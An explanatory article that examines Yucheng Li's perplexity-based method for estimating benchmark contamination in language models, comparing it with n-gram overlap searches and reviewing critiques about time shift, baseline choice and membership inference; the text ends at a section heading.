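# Estimating benchmark contamination from perplexity: Yucheng Li's 2023 method

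## Benchmark contamination and how the perplexity test works

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test examples, or parts of them, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and researchers compare models by their scores on it. Many benchmarks draw on public web pages such as Wikipedia articles, news stories and posted exam papers. Developers also train language models on text scraped from the web, so test material often ends up in the training data unintentionally. A model can then score well by recalling the test, even if it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure.

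Contamination can be found by searching the training data for the test examples, but few people can do this because most developers do not publish the data. In *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023), Yucheng Li of the University of Surrey proposed a test that does not require access to it. The test uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It compares the model's perplexity on the benchmark with its perplexity on two reference sets of similar text, one that was probably in the training data and one written after the model's release. If the benchmark's perplexity is close to that of the older text, Li takes this as a sign that the model has memorised the benchmark. Li found signs of memorisation in four models on reading-comprehension and summarisation benchmarks, but not on a small sample of multiple-choice questions.

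### Types of contamination

Li distinguishes two kinds of contamination, following Jesse Dodge and colleagues in 2021. In input contamination, the training data contains the passage or question but not the answer. In input-and-label contamination, it contains both, which is generally worse because the model can memorise the question and answer as a pair.

Input contamination can still help a model. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, consists of Wikipedia passages with questions about them. A model trained on Wikipedia has probably processed these passages and the rest of the articles they come from, even if its training data contained no SQuAD questions. In *LatestEval*, a follow-up paper on building benchmarks from newly published text, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) cite their earlier analysis, in which contamination raised scores even where it did not give away the answer, and larger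 models gained more from it.

The effect of contamination on scores varies a good deal. In figures Li collects from developers' reports, GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) did 1–2% worse on the uncontaminated examples of two benchmarks, PIQA and ReCoRD, and 6% worse on those of SQuAD, where OpenAI had flagged 94% of the examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta scored 63.5 on the clean part of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and 78.8 on the contaminated part. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since the contaminated examples may also have been easier. Contamination makes scores difficult to interpret, according to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Poulton, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), because it is unclear whether a better score reflects an improvement in the ability being tested.

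### The usual check and who can run it

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for n-gram overlap between the test and training data. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model splits text). Developers search the training data for each test example's n-grams and flag the example if enough of them appear. They then compare the model's scores on flagged and unflagged examples.

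Developers differ on how much overlap counts as contamination. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged any example that shared a single 13-gram with the training data. For PaLM, a 2022 model, Google flagged an example only if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. These rules can classify the same text differently. Suppose a 100-word passage shares one 20-word quotation with a page in the training data, and nothing else. GPT-3's rule flags the passage, but PaLM's does not, because the quotation accounts for only 13 of the passage's 93 8-grams, or 14%.

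Dodge and colleagues searched for the whole input of each test example, after standardizing capitalization and punctuation. Meta, for Llama 2, matched token by token. Because the methods differ, the contamination rates that Li quotes are hard to compare. Dodge and colleagues found exact matches for roughly 2% to 50% of examples across the parts of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. OpenAI flagged over 90% of examples in three reading benchmarks, QuAC, SQuAD v2 and DROP. Meta reported over 16% for MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with about 11% of examples seriously contaminated, meaning that more than 80% of their tokens had leaked.

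All of these checks require the training data, which the developers of many closed models treat as a trade secret, as Li and colleagues note. According to the guide to OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, the open-source community also often publishes only a model's parameters and not its training sets. The same is true of many fine-tuned models that hobbyists and small groups release. Outsiders then have only the developer's own report, and Li (2023) complained in *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Llama Series Models* that such internal analyses often lack transparency and completeness. Searching a modern training set also takes a lot of computation.

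### Low perplexity as a sign of memorisation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that come next in the training texts. A text from the training data therefore tends to get higher probabilities, and so lower perplexity, than a comparable text from outside it. Li takes this idea from work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2021 and 2022, and cites them for the definition that a model has memorised a sequence if its perplexity on that sequence is considerably smaller.

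Much of the literature uses a stricter standard for memorisation. According to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025), the most common procedure is to give the model the beginning of a training example and count the example as extractable only if the model generates the matching continuation. A text can fail that test and still have unusually low perplexity, so "memorised" in Li's sense covers weaker effects of training than verbatim recall.

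The *LatestEval* experiments provide direct evidence on the premise. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of five models with 350 million to 30 billion parameters on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles widely used for training. They compared it with the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text created after April 2023, when all five were already out. Perplexity was much lower on Wikitext, as the premise predicts. However, old and new articles also differ in subject and wording, and this difference, known as time shift, can change perplexity by itself.

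Membership inference is the general problem of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) connects it mainly with worries about copyrighted material. Researchers commonly grade a membership detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li reports no AUC. The perplexity test gives one verdict on a whole benchmark rather than classifying individual examples as seen or unseen.

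The perplexity test also requires the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text the tester supplies. Published weights or an API that returns those probabilities are enough, but a chat window that returns only finished answers is not.

### The procedure

Benchmarks come as structured records, so each example must be turned into a single piece of text before its perplexity can be computed. Li calls this step verbalisation. The paper illustrates it with a SQuAD record about the rapper Kanye West, which has separate fields for title, context, question and answer. A template joins the fields in that order, with a label before each. The question is what happened after West made a controversial statement, and the text ends with the answer, that Rick Kaplan cut off the microphone and cut away to Chris Tucker.

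The model then processes this text, d, and the tester records the probability q that the model gives to each token dᵢ in view of the tokens before it. With N tokens in the text, the formula is

P(d) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ q(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

Each token contributes the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. A token with probability 1 contributes 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 contributes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 contributes 10 bits. P(d) is the average over all tokens in the text. Strictly, it is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, so the ordinary perplexity is 2^P(d). Averaging P(d) over all the examples gives one number for the benchmark.

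The tester next assembles the two reference sets. The memorised baseline is text from the benchmark's source that was probably in the model's training data. The tester cannot inspect that data, so Li relies on what developers have disclosed about the period it covers. For a model trained on a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, for example, the tester collects articles as they stood in 2019. The clean baseline is text from the same source written after the model's release, which the model cannot have been trained on. In the Wikipedia experiments, the memorised text dates from 2016 to 2019 for GPT-3 and from June to August 2022 for Meta's LLaMA models. The clean text dates from June and July 2023 for all of them.

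Both baseline sets have to resemble the benchmark in source, format and length. Source matters because some kinds of prose are more predictable than others, so a benchmark of BBC news stories needs BBC stories as its baselines. Format matters because template labels and lists of answer choices differ from ordinary prose in how predictable they are, so a multiple-choice benchmark needs baselines with a question, choices and an answer. Length matters because a model has little context for the first words of a text and more for each later word, so longer texts tend to have fewer bits per token whether or not they were in the training data. Li therefore truncates the Wikipedia articles to the average length of the benchmarks' passages.

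Matching the format was awkward in practice because new Wikipedia articles do not come with SQuAD-style questions and answers. For the reading-comprehension benchmarks, Li therefore measured the passages without questions and answers, although the template in the illustration includes them. Low perplexity on these passages is at most a sign of input contamination.

The tester computes each baseline's average perplexity in the same way and checks which is closer to the benchmark's. Li infers a high degree of memorisation if the memorised baseline is closer, and low or negligible memorisation if the clean one is.

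### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These contribute 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, for a total of 8 bits, or 2 bits per token. P(d) is therefore 2, and the ordinary perplexity is 2², or 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Now suppose that the tester has done this for a whole benchmark and both baselines, with these results:

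| Text | Average bits per token | Ordinary perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised baseline | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Benchmark | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Clean baseline | 3.6 | 12.1 |

The benchmark is 0.1 bits from the memorised baseline and 0.5 bits from the clean one. By Li's rule the model shows a high degree of memorisation.

The score of 3.1 is hard to interpret without the two baselines. A text can be easy to predict because the model was trained on it, but also because it is formulaic or uses common words. Scores also vary between models, because a stronger model predicts all text better and models that split text into different tokens have their bits averaged over different units. Suppose that a second model also averages 3.1 bits on the benchmark, but 2.4 on its memorised baseline and 3.0 on its clean one. The benchmark then looks like text that this model has never processed, which is the opposite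 of what the same score suggested for the first model.

The verdict depends on both baselines, so a flaw in either one affects it, and the paper's example of a clean text is flawed. Li illustrates the baselines with two versions of the opening of the Wikipedia article on Kanye West. The version from 23 December 2019 is the memorised example for GPT-3, and the version from September 2023 is the clean example. Editors had reworked the page in between, but much of the earlier text survived. Both versions contain the phrase "Intent on pursuing a solo career as a rapper", along with the details that West was born in Atlanta, raised in Chicago and produced for Roc-A-Fella Records in the early 2000s. A model trained on the 2019 page would predict those parts of the 2023 page well.

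Such an error would make contamination harder to detect. Leftover sentences lower the clean baseline's perplexity, bringing it closer to that of the memorised baseline. If they lowered the clean figure in the invented example from 3.6 to 3.2 bits, the benchmark at 3.1 would lie exactly halfway between the baselines and the test would be inconclusive. It is unclear how much this problem affects the actual experiments. Li describes their clean texts as the latest Wikipedia articles created in June and July 2023, which could mean new pages or new revisions of old ones.

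### What the paper leaves undefined

Li refers to "significant memorisation" but does not set a distance at which memorisation becomes significant. In the example, the nearer-baseline rule counts any benchmark below 3.3 bits as closer to memorised text, so it groups a benchmark at 3.29 with one at 3.1 rather than one at 3.31.

The method also has no test of statistical significance. Perplexity varies from passage to passage, because a list of chemical compounds, for example, is harder to predict than the opening of a biography. Another sample of new articles might have averaged 3.4 bits instead of 3.6. To judge whether a gap between two averages is larger than chance would produce, a reader needs to know how many texts went into each average and how much their perplexity varies. The paper's description of its experiments gives neither figure for the baselines.

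Finally, the paper gives no way to convert a distance into the share of examples leaked. In the worked example, the benchmark's average of 3.1 bits is five-sixths of the way from the clean baseline (3.6) to the memorised one (3.0). This would mean that five-sixths of the examples had leaked if every leaked example scored 3.0 bits and every other example 3.6. But a model may have been trained on a leaked example many times and predict it far better than it predicts ordinary training text. If leaked examples scored 2.1 bits, a leak of one-third of the benchmark would produce the same average.

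The average can also hide contamination that affects only a few examples. Suppose 5% of the examples appear in the training data so often that they score 0.6 bits, and the rest score 3.6. The benchmark averages 3.45 bits and appears clean, though the model can very likely recite the contaminated 5%. An n-gram search of the training data would identify those examples.

### Publication record

Li posted *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* on the preprint server arXiv in September 2023. The website of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has a 2025 entry for it with the same abstract but does not name a track or workshop. It is most likely a workshop paper, because the entry's web address has the same form as that of *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues), which the site labels a workshop poster. Main-conference posters, such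 as *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2025), have addresses of a different form. The specific workshop is unknown. The paper is not in the programme that ICLR published for that year's workshop on data problems for foundation models, where it would have fitted well.

The procedure did reach the main proceedings of a large conference as part of another paper, *LatestEval*, which presents the perplexity comparison again, as a new method for measuring contamination. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists that paper under AAAI 2024 on its *Yucheng Li 0001* page.

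## What the test found on reading, summarisation and multiple-choice benchmarks

Li ran the perplexity test on GPT-3 and on LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The paper presents the results only as charts, so readers can see which texts had lower perplexity but not by exactly how much.

### Reading comprehension

QuAC, BoolQ and SQuAD v2 all ask questions about Wikipedia passages. QuAC's questions form a conversation, BoolQ's have yes-or-no answers, and SQuAD v2 includes questions the passage does not answer. Li compared the passages, which average 107 words, with the older and newer Wikipedia text.

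GPT-3, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-30B had lower perplexity on the benchmarks than on the clean baseline, and Li judged that these models had largely memorised the benchmarks. The effect was weaker in LLaMA-7B, which Li judged to have memorised them "to some extent".

The LLaMA models share one training corpus, so a benchmark in one model's training data is in the others' too. If the size effect is real, it reflects how much of the benchmark each model retained.

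Stronger memorisation does not always inflate scores more. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues estimated how many points contaminated examples add to LLaMA models' scores. The gain grew with model size on MMLU and several other benchmarks, but shrank on TriviaQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. They suspect the larger models already do so well on those three that contamination can add little.

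### OpenAI's overlap figures for the same benchmarks

OpenAI had already searched GPT-3's training data for all three reading benchmarks, so we can check Li's results for one of the four models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) flagged examples by the 13-gram rule and compared GPT-3's score on all examples with its score on the unflagged ones. The scores below are percentages. BoolQ is scored by accuracy and the other two by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

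| Benchmark | Examples flagged | Score on all examples | Score on unflagged examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,315 of 7,353 (99%) | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD v2 | 11,136 of 11,873 (94%) | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| BoolQ | 1,955 of 3,270 (60%) | 76.0 | 76.3 |

These rates are consistent with Li's result for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues also inspected some of the matches in QuAC and SQuAD v2 by hand. Every match they inspected was input contamination, meaning that the training data contained the source passage but not the question and answer.

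The overlap figures are still weak confirmation. A single shared quotation is enough to flag a passage, and OpenAI searched its whole corpus even though GPT-3 trained on only 40% of the filtered web pages in it. The scores also show little benefit from contamination. GPT-3 did about 2% worse on the unflagged SQuAD v2 examples than on the full set, and slightly better on the unflagged BoolQ examples. Only 38 QuAC examples were unflagged, too few for a useful comparison. The 6% drop Li reports on SQuAD appears to be a misreading, because 6% is the share of SQuAD v2 examples that OpenAI left unflagged.

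There is also some direct evidence for the LLaMA models. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues searched C4, a filtered web crawl that Meta later included in LLaMA's training data, for several benchmarks, including QNLI, which is built from SQuAD's passages and questions. C4 contained 53.6% of the QNLI test sentences word for word but only 1.8% of the questions, which again points to input contamination. The search found only 2.4% of BoolQ inputs, but it required the whole input to match, so it would miss a passage with even one edited word.

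### The repeat in *LatestEval*

In *LatestEval*, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three LLaMA models and two smaller models from Meta's OPT family. They used Wikitext as the memorised baseline and newer Wikipedia text as the clean one.

BoolQ and QuAC again looked memorised. On all five models, their perplexity was very close to that of Wikitext and well below that of the new Wikipedia text. SQuAD v2's perplexity was close to that of the new text on both OPT models and LLaMA-7B, and fell substantially only on LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-30B. Li and colleagues concluded that the small models had not memorised SQuAD v2.

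This qualifies the first paper's finding that LLaMA-7B seemed to have memorised all three benchmarks to some extent. The choice of baseline may explain the difference. Suppose that a benchmark averages 3.2 bits per token and the clean baseline 3.6. With a memorised baseline of 3.0 bits, the benchmark is closer to the memorised text. With an easier memorised text that averages 2.6 bits, the same benchmark is closer to the clean text. Wikitext could be easier because it is a standard dataset and models may have trained on several copies of it. Without the underlying numbers, it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

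Searches of other training corpora also give conflicting answers for SQuAD:

- Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched for 1,000 SQuAD passages in two public corpora. They counted a passage as contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The rate was 2.8% in the Pile, an older collection, and 40.1% in DCLM-baseline, a much larger set of web pages.
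- Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 99% of QuAC, 96% of BoolQ and 0% of SQuAD as contaminated. This is the same split that *LatestEval* found on small models. However, Meta set the threshold for each benchmark at the point where contamination appeared to raise scores the most. Lower thresholds flagged much of SQuAD but showed no gain in scores, so the 0% does not mean that the passages were absent.

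Neither search covers the training data of the models that Li tested. Together they suggest that SQuAD passages are common in web data, though often incomplete or slightly changed, and that a model may gain little from them. If so, a small model could plausibly show no clear sign of memorisation.

*LatestEval* also introduces a benchmark of the same name, which Li and colleagues tested in the same way. Its passages come from arXiv papers, BBC news stories and the introductory files of GitHub projects, collected in the first week of July 2023. The passages' perplexity was close to or higher than that of new Wikipedia text, which the paper presents as evidence of negligible memorisation.

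The comparison breaks the method's own rule that baselines should come from the benchmark's source. Research papers and software instructions may be harder to predict than encyclopedia articles even when a model has trained on them. Older papers, news stories and project files would have made a better baseline for memorised text. The conclusion is still very likely correct because the passages are newer than all five models, which is stronger evidence than their perplexity.

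Li and colleagues could not run the perplexity comparison on GPT-4, a closed model, so they gave it the beginning of a test passage and checked whether it continued with the original wording. They show one passage per benchmark, taking the first example from each to avoid choosing favourable ones. GPT-4 reproduced much of the BoolQ passage, about the Persian language, and of the QuAC passage, about speakers of Malayalam. It reproduced part of the SQuAD passage, about the singer Beyoncé, and little or nothing of a *LatestEval* passage about Britain's health service. One passage is not enough to tell how much of a benchmark a model has memorised. GPT-4 could also have learned the Wikipedia passages from Wikipedia itself or from one of its many copies.

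### Summarisation

XSum pairs BBC news articles with summaries. Li included both in the test, so in principle it could detect contamination of the summaries as well as the articles. But the summary is usually one sentence and the average text is 358 words long, so the article largely determines the result. The clean baseline was BBC news from June 2023, cut to the same length. Li does not say whether the baseline articles also had summaries attached.

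Li again found significant memorisation in all four models. XSum's perplexity on LLaMA-30B was even lower than the memorised baseline's. The nearer-baseline rule still classifies XSum as memorised, but the result is odd because the memorised baseline is supposed to represent text from the training data.

The most likely explanation is a mistake in the baseline. Li took the BBC articles for the memorised baseline from the same period as the Wikipedia text, which for LLaMA is June to August 2022. Those are the dates of the Wikipedia copy that Meta used, but the general web pages in the training data were crawled between 2017 and 2020, according to Meta's LLaMA paper. BBC stories from the summer of 2022 were therefore probably not in the training data. If so, Li compared XSum with two sets of unseen news, and the comparison with the memorised baseline is of little use for any of the LLaMA models.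 XSum dates from 2018, so its articles could have been in those crawls.

Other evidence does suggest that LLaMA was exposed to XSum. Dodge and colleagues found 15.49% of XSum's test summaries word for word in C4, and they note that these were not trivial sentences that might match by chance. Finding a summary is more serious than finding a Wikipedia passage, because the summary is the answer the model has to produce. However, the exact search did not find about 85% of the summaries, so the result does not show that most of XSum had leaked.

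### Multiple-choice questions

For multiple-choice questions, Li used MMLU, which covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Because MMLU is so large, Li tested only a few quizzes. The appendix lists five sources:

- a computer-security course at MIT
- New York State's 2019 English and mathematics tests for grades 3 to 8
- a college communications exam
- the final round of a 2019 astronomy competition
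- a website of machine-learning questions from 2020

Most of the quizzes were PDF files, which Li converted to Word documents before extracting the text.

In this experiment, Li plotted the perplexity of quizzes dated from 2017 to 2023 and looked for a trend, without using the two baselines. If a model had trained on the older quizzes, they should have lower perplexity than those written after its release. Li found no relationship between date and perplexity and concluded that these quizzes posed no significant contamination risk. Li suggested that most of them had been left out of training because they were PDFs.

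The absence of a trend is weaker evidence than a comparison with two matched baselines, because quizzes from different years may also differ in subject and difficulty. A reading test for eight-year-olds and an astronomy paper full of formulas would have very different perplexities even if the model had seen neither, and with so few quizzes such differences could hide the effect of training. Errors in converting the PDFs add more noise. Some of the quizzes also date from after MMLU's release in 2020, so they were not part of it and can only be newer material from similar sources.

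Searches of training data give a different result for MMLU as a whole. In its *Llama 2* (2023) paper, Meta reported that 2,180 of the 14,042 test questions had at least 20% of their tokens matched in its training data. That is 15.5%, slightly less than the "over 16%" that Li quotes. In 1,536 questions (10.9%), the match was at least 80%. Meta counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, so common phrases cannot account for these figures.

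The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 78.2 on the heavily matched questions and 68.0 on those with less than 20% overlap. Its average over the whole benchmark was about 68.9, so contamination may have added roughly one point. Meta found the clearest effect in the humanities questions. In the same table, this model's HellaSwag scores are 80.0 on the clean part and 92.2 on the heavily contaminated part, but Li quotes them as 63.5 and 78.8.

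Llama 2 is a later model than those Li tested, with different training data, so Meta's figures do not directly contradict Li's result. Singh and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they searched the training data of the original LLaMA models. They found substantial contamination of MMLU and estimated that it added at least 10 points to the score of the largest, 65-billion-parameter model. Their criterion was much looser than Meta's because they flagged a question if its longest match covered about 8% of its tokens. Such a short match might have little effect on a question's average perplexity. The flagged questions may also have been inherently easier, which would exaggerate the estimated gain.

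MMLU questions also appear outside PDF files. Xu and colleagues searched for 1,000 of them and found 13.2% largely intact in the Pile and 27.7% in DCLM-baseline. Across all the benchmarks they studied, most of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer. Li's quizzes may well have been clean, but they are too few, and too unlike the rest of MMLU, to show that the whole benchmark was clean.

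## Whether low perplexity shows that a benchmark was seen in training

The main objection to the perplexity test is that its clean baseline text is not only unseen but also newer than the benchmark, and a model may predict newer text less well for that reason alone. New people, products and events appear in the news, vocabulary changes, and new Wikipedia pages tend to cover subjects that editors had not covered in twenty years. Even a month can make a difference. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that arXiv papers from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from one conference's template.

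The memorised baseline does not solve the problem, because that text is both older and seen. The two baselines fill only two of the three possible cells in this table:

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Older text | Memorised baseline | No reference set |
| Newer text | Impossible | Clean baseline |

A model's perplexity on a 2018 benchmark could be close to its perplexity on the memorised baseline even if the benchmark was not in its training data, because both texts are old. The test would then wrongly indicate memorisation. To rule this out, a tester needs older text that was not in the training data.

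### Older text held out of training

Pythia is a family of open models trained on the Pile. The Pile's creators set aside part of each source for validation and testing, so the held-out texts come from the same sources and period as the training texts.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, used this held-out text for the closest available test of the objection. Their detector was Min-K% Prob rather than plain perplexity. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It scores a text by the average log-probability of its least likely tokens. Shi and colleagues used the lowest 20%, so in a 100-token text only the 20 least likely tokens count. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a seen text contains fewer of them.

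Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia pages about events. They treated 394 pages from before 2017 as seen, and used 394 pages created after the start of 2023 as unseen. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for plain perplexity. However, the unseen pages were also all newer than the seen ones, as in Li's clean baseline.

Maini and colleagues compared three pairs of Wikipedia texts on Pythia models:

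| Texts treated as seen | Texts treated as unseen | AUC of Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|
| Older pages (WikiMIA) | Pages from after 2023 began (WikiMIA) | About 0.7 |
| The Pile's training pages | The Pile's held-out pages | About 0.5 |
| The Pile's held-out pages | Pages from after 2023 began | 0.7 |

The models in the last comparison had trained on neither set, but the detector still labelled the held-out pages as seen about as successfully as it had labelled the older WikiMIA pages. When both sets came from the same period, it did no better than guessing. The detector was therefore detecting the age of the text.

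This is strong evidence against Min-K% Prob as tested on WikiMIA, but it applies to Li's method only by analogy. Min-K% Prob uses only the least likely tokens, which probably include many new names, so it could be more sensitive to time shift than perplexity, which averages over all tokens.

### The same problem with plain perplexity

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several detectors, including one that ranks texts by the model's loss alone. This loss is the same as Li's P(d) except for the base of the logarithm. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and texts of at most 200 words. The detector's AUC for distinguishing seen Wikipedia text from held-out Wikipedia text of the same period was between 0.503 and 0.516.

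Duan and colleagues then replaced the held-out articles with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC rose to between 0.643, for a model with 160 million parameters, and 0.680, for the largest model. The newer articles came from RealTimeData, a collection they credit to Yucheng Li, Frank Guerin and Chenghua Lin, so the comparison used much the same kind of clean text as Li's own method.

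By a rough calculation, time shift made the gap between the two groups more than ten times as large for the largest model. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC of 0.516 with same-period text means that their averages differ by about 0.06 standard deviations, and the AUC of 0.680 with newer text means that they differ by about 0.66.

Time shift alone could also explain why Li found a stronger signal in the larger LLaMA models, which Li took as a sign of greater memorisation. In Duan and colleagues' time-shifted comparison, the signal grew with model size, although their same-period comparison stayed close to chance at every size.

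Duan and colleagues traced the shift to differences in wording. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer articles. When they kept only the held-out articles with an overlap of at most 20%, the largest model's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.666 without any newer text. The remaining articles may have been unusual and so harder to predict. Alternatively, the model may have partly seen the removed articles through quotations and copies elsewhere. If so, comparisons that treat held-out text from the same period as unseen somewhat understate what perplexity can detect.

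### Telling the texts apart without a model

Das and colleagues showed that older text is easy to separate from newer text without a language model. Their classifiers used only the words in each text. On Duan and colleagues' time-shifted Wikipedia comparison, such a classifier reached an AUC of 0.799, while the best detector with access to a model had reached 0.796. On WikiMIA, a word-based classifier identified 94.7% of the older pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. The best published detector identified 43.2% at the same false positive rate.

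A good result on such a test set is therefore no evidence that a detector recognises training data, since the same result is possible without a model. That possibility does not prove that the detectors relied on dates. Researchers still use these sets. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) evaluates a new detector on WikiMIA, a similar set from Stack Exchange, and MIMIR, Duan and colleagues' same-period benchmark. *Gap-K%* (2026) also uses both WikiMIA and MIMIR, and calls MIMIR the more challenging of the two.

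Subject matter can mislead a detector, as age can. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) tested perplexity on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each of 11 parts of the Pile. Within each part, the AUC for the first 200 tokens was between 0.478 and 0.521. When the seen and unseen texts came from different parts, the AUC could be high or low, depending on which kind of text was easier to predict. Average perplexity was 3.0 for computer code and 13.9 for general web pages, whether or not the model had seen them, so unseen code would look far more memorised than web pages from the training data.

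Li's rule that baselines must match the benchmark's source and format guards against this error but not against time shift, because the clean baseline has to be newer than the model.

### Problems with the memorised baseline

The memorised baseline is uncertain too. For LLaMA, Li relied on Meta's report that its Wikipedia copy dated from the summer of 2022. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured LLaMA's perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. Perplexity was lowest on versions dated between 2017 and 2020.

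This is probably because web crawls contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages. Cheng and colleagues examined RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found in it matched versions from before 2023. Many were duplicates that the developers' filters had missed, some differing only in spacing or citation numbers.

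For LLaMA, this probably biases Li's test towards finding memorisation. Text from 2022 is likely to have a higher perplexity than text from 2017 to 2020, which appeared more often in LLaMA's training data. Suppose the memorised baseline is 3.2 bits per token when it should be 3.0, and the clean baseline is 3.6. The halfway point moves from 3.3 to 3.4, so a benchmark at 3.35 is classed as memorised instead of clean. Li's three reading benchmarks were published in 2018 and 2019, so their passages come from roughly the period that LLaMA predicts best. The bias may be small for ordinary articles, which change less between 2019 and 2022 than heavily edited ones. It should not affect GPT-3, whose memorised baseline dates from 2016 to 2019.

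LLaMA's BBC baseline has a more serious problem, since its articles were probably not in the training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, a later paper by Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), supports this. It measured how well models compressed text from each month between 2017 and 2023. Compression depends on the same token probabilities as perplexity, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. LLaMA's results on BBC news worsened sharply after early 2020, more than two years before the supposedly memorised articles appeared.

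The same experiment helps to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of newer text. LLaMA and Llama 2, whose training data runs to September 2022, did about equally well on BBC news up to January 2020. After that, LLaMA did worse, while Llama 2 stayed steady until its own cutoff. Both models were tested on the same articles, so the articles' difficulty cannot explain the difference. The most likely reason is Llama 2's newer training data, but Llama 2 could have learned the new names and events from pages other than the test articles. Li and colleagues interpret the decline as a failure to generalise to new text.

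Inherent difficulty probably plays some part as well. Gzip, a compression program with no knowledge of the world, needed about 2% more space for BBC text from 2023 than for earlier BBC text, while LLaMA-13B needed about 6% more. Gzip compressed the 2023 Wikipedia text slightly better than the older versions, so less repetitive wording does not explain LLaMA's worse result there.

### Whether averaging rescues the test

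Defenders of Li's method can reply that most of its critics tried to classify single texts, while Li averages over a whole benchmark. A signal too weak to classify one text can still be visible in an average. If training lowered a text's score by 0.06 bits per token, and scores varied between texts with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, the AUC for single texts would be only about 0.53. But with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts, the gap between the averages would be more than twice its standard error, so it would probably not be due to chance.

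Averaging over more articles reduces random variation but not systematic differences. If newer text is 0.4 bits harder to predict on average, a larger sample won't remove that gap, and would make the tester more confident in the wrong explanation for it.

Fu and colleagues also report average perplexity for seen and unseen texts in each of the 11 parts of the Pile, with no time shift between the two groups. The seen texts had a lower average in four parts, a higher average in four and the same average to one decimal place in three. No difference exceeded 0.3, and perplexity varied enough between texts for chance to explain all the differences. Even with 1,000 texts on each side, comparing averages showed no consistent sign that ordinary training text had been seen.

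### Whether repetition rescues it

A better reply is that the critics tested models on text the models had seen only once or twice. Fu and colleagues note that their Pythia model had seen each text at most twice, which makes memorisation difficult. The standard version of the Pile includes its Wikipedia section three times, but that section was not among their 11 parts. Duan and colleagues used Pythia models that had made about one pass through a deduplicated Pile. By contrast, a well-known Wikipedia passage may have dozens of copies on the web.

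Repetition makes training data easier to detect. Duan and colleagues tested a series of models trained for between one and 14 passes over their data, and detection improved steadily with the number of passes. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on the standard Pile had a sharp dip in perplexity on versions of Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile includes three times. Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile did not have this dip. Time shift cannot easily explain the dip, because the articles were the same and the versions were only months apart.

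Perplexity can also work well after fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a small dataset, but not always. In the 2025 version of their paper, Fu and colleagues tested a medical model that had been fine-tuned with two passes over its data. Perplexity separated seen from unseen examples with an AUC of 0.994 on one of the model's datasets, but only 0.589 on another.

The passages in SQuAD, QuAC and BoolQ come from widely copied pages, so Li's findings on these benchmarks are more plausible than the near-chance results on Pythia suggest. This copying makes it more likely that part of the perplexity gap comes from exposure in training, but a tester can't tell how large that part is with Li's two baselines.

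### A valid comparison: dataset inference

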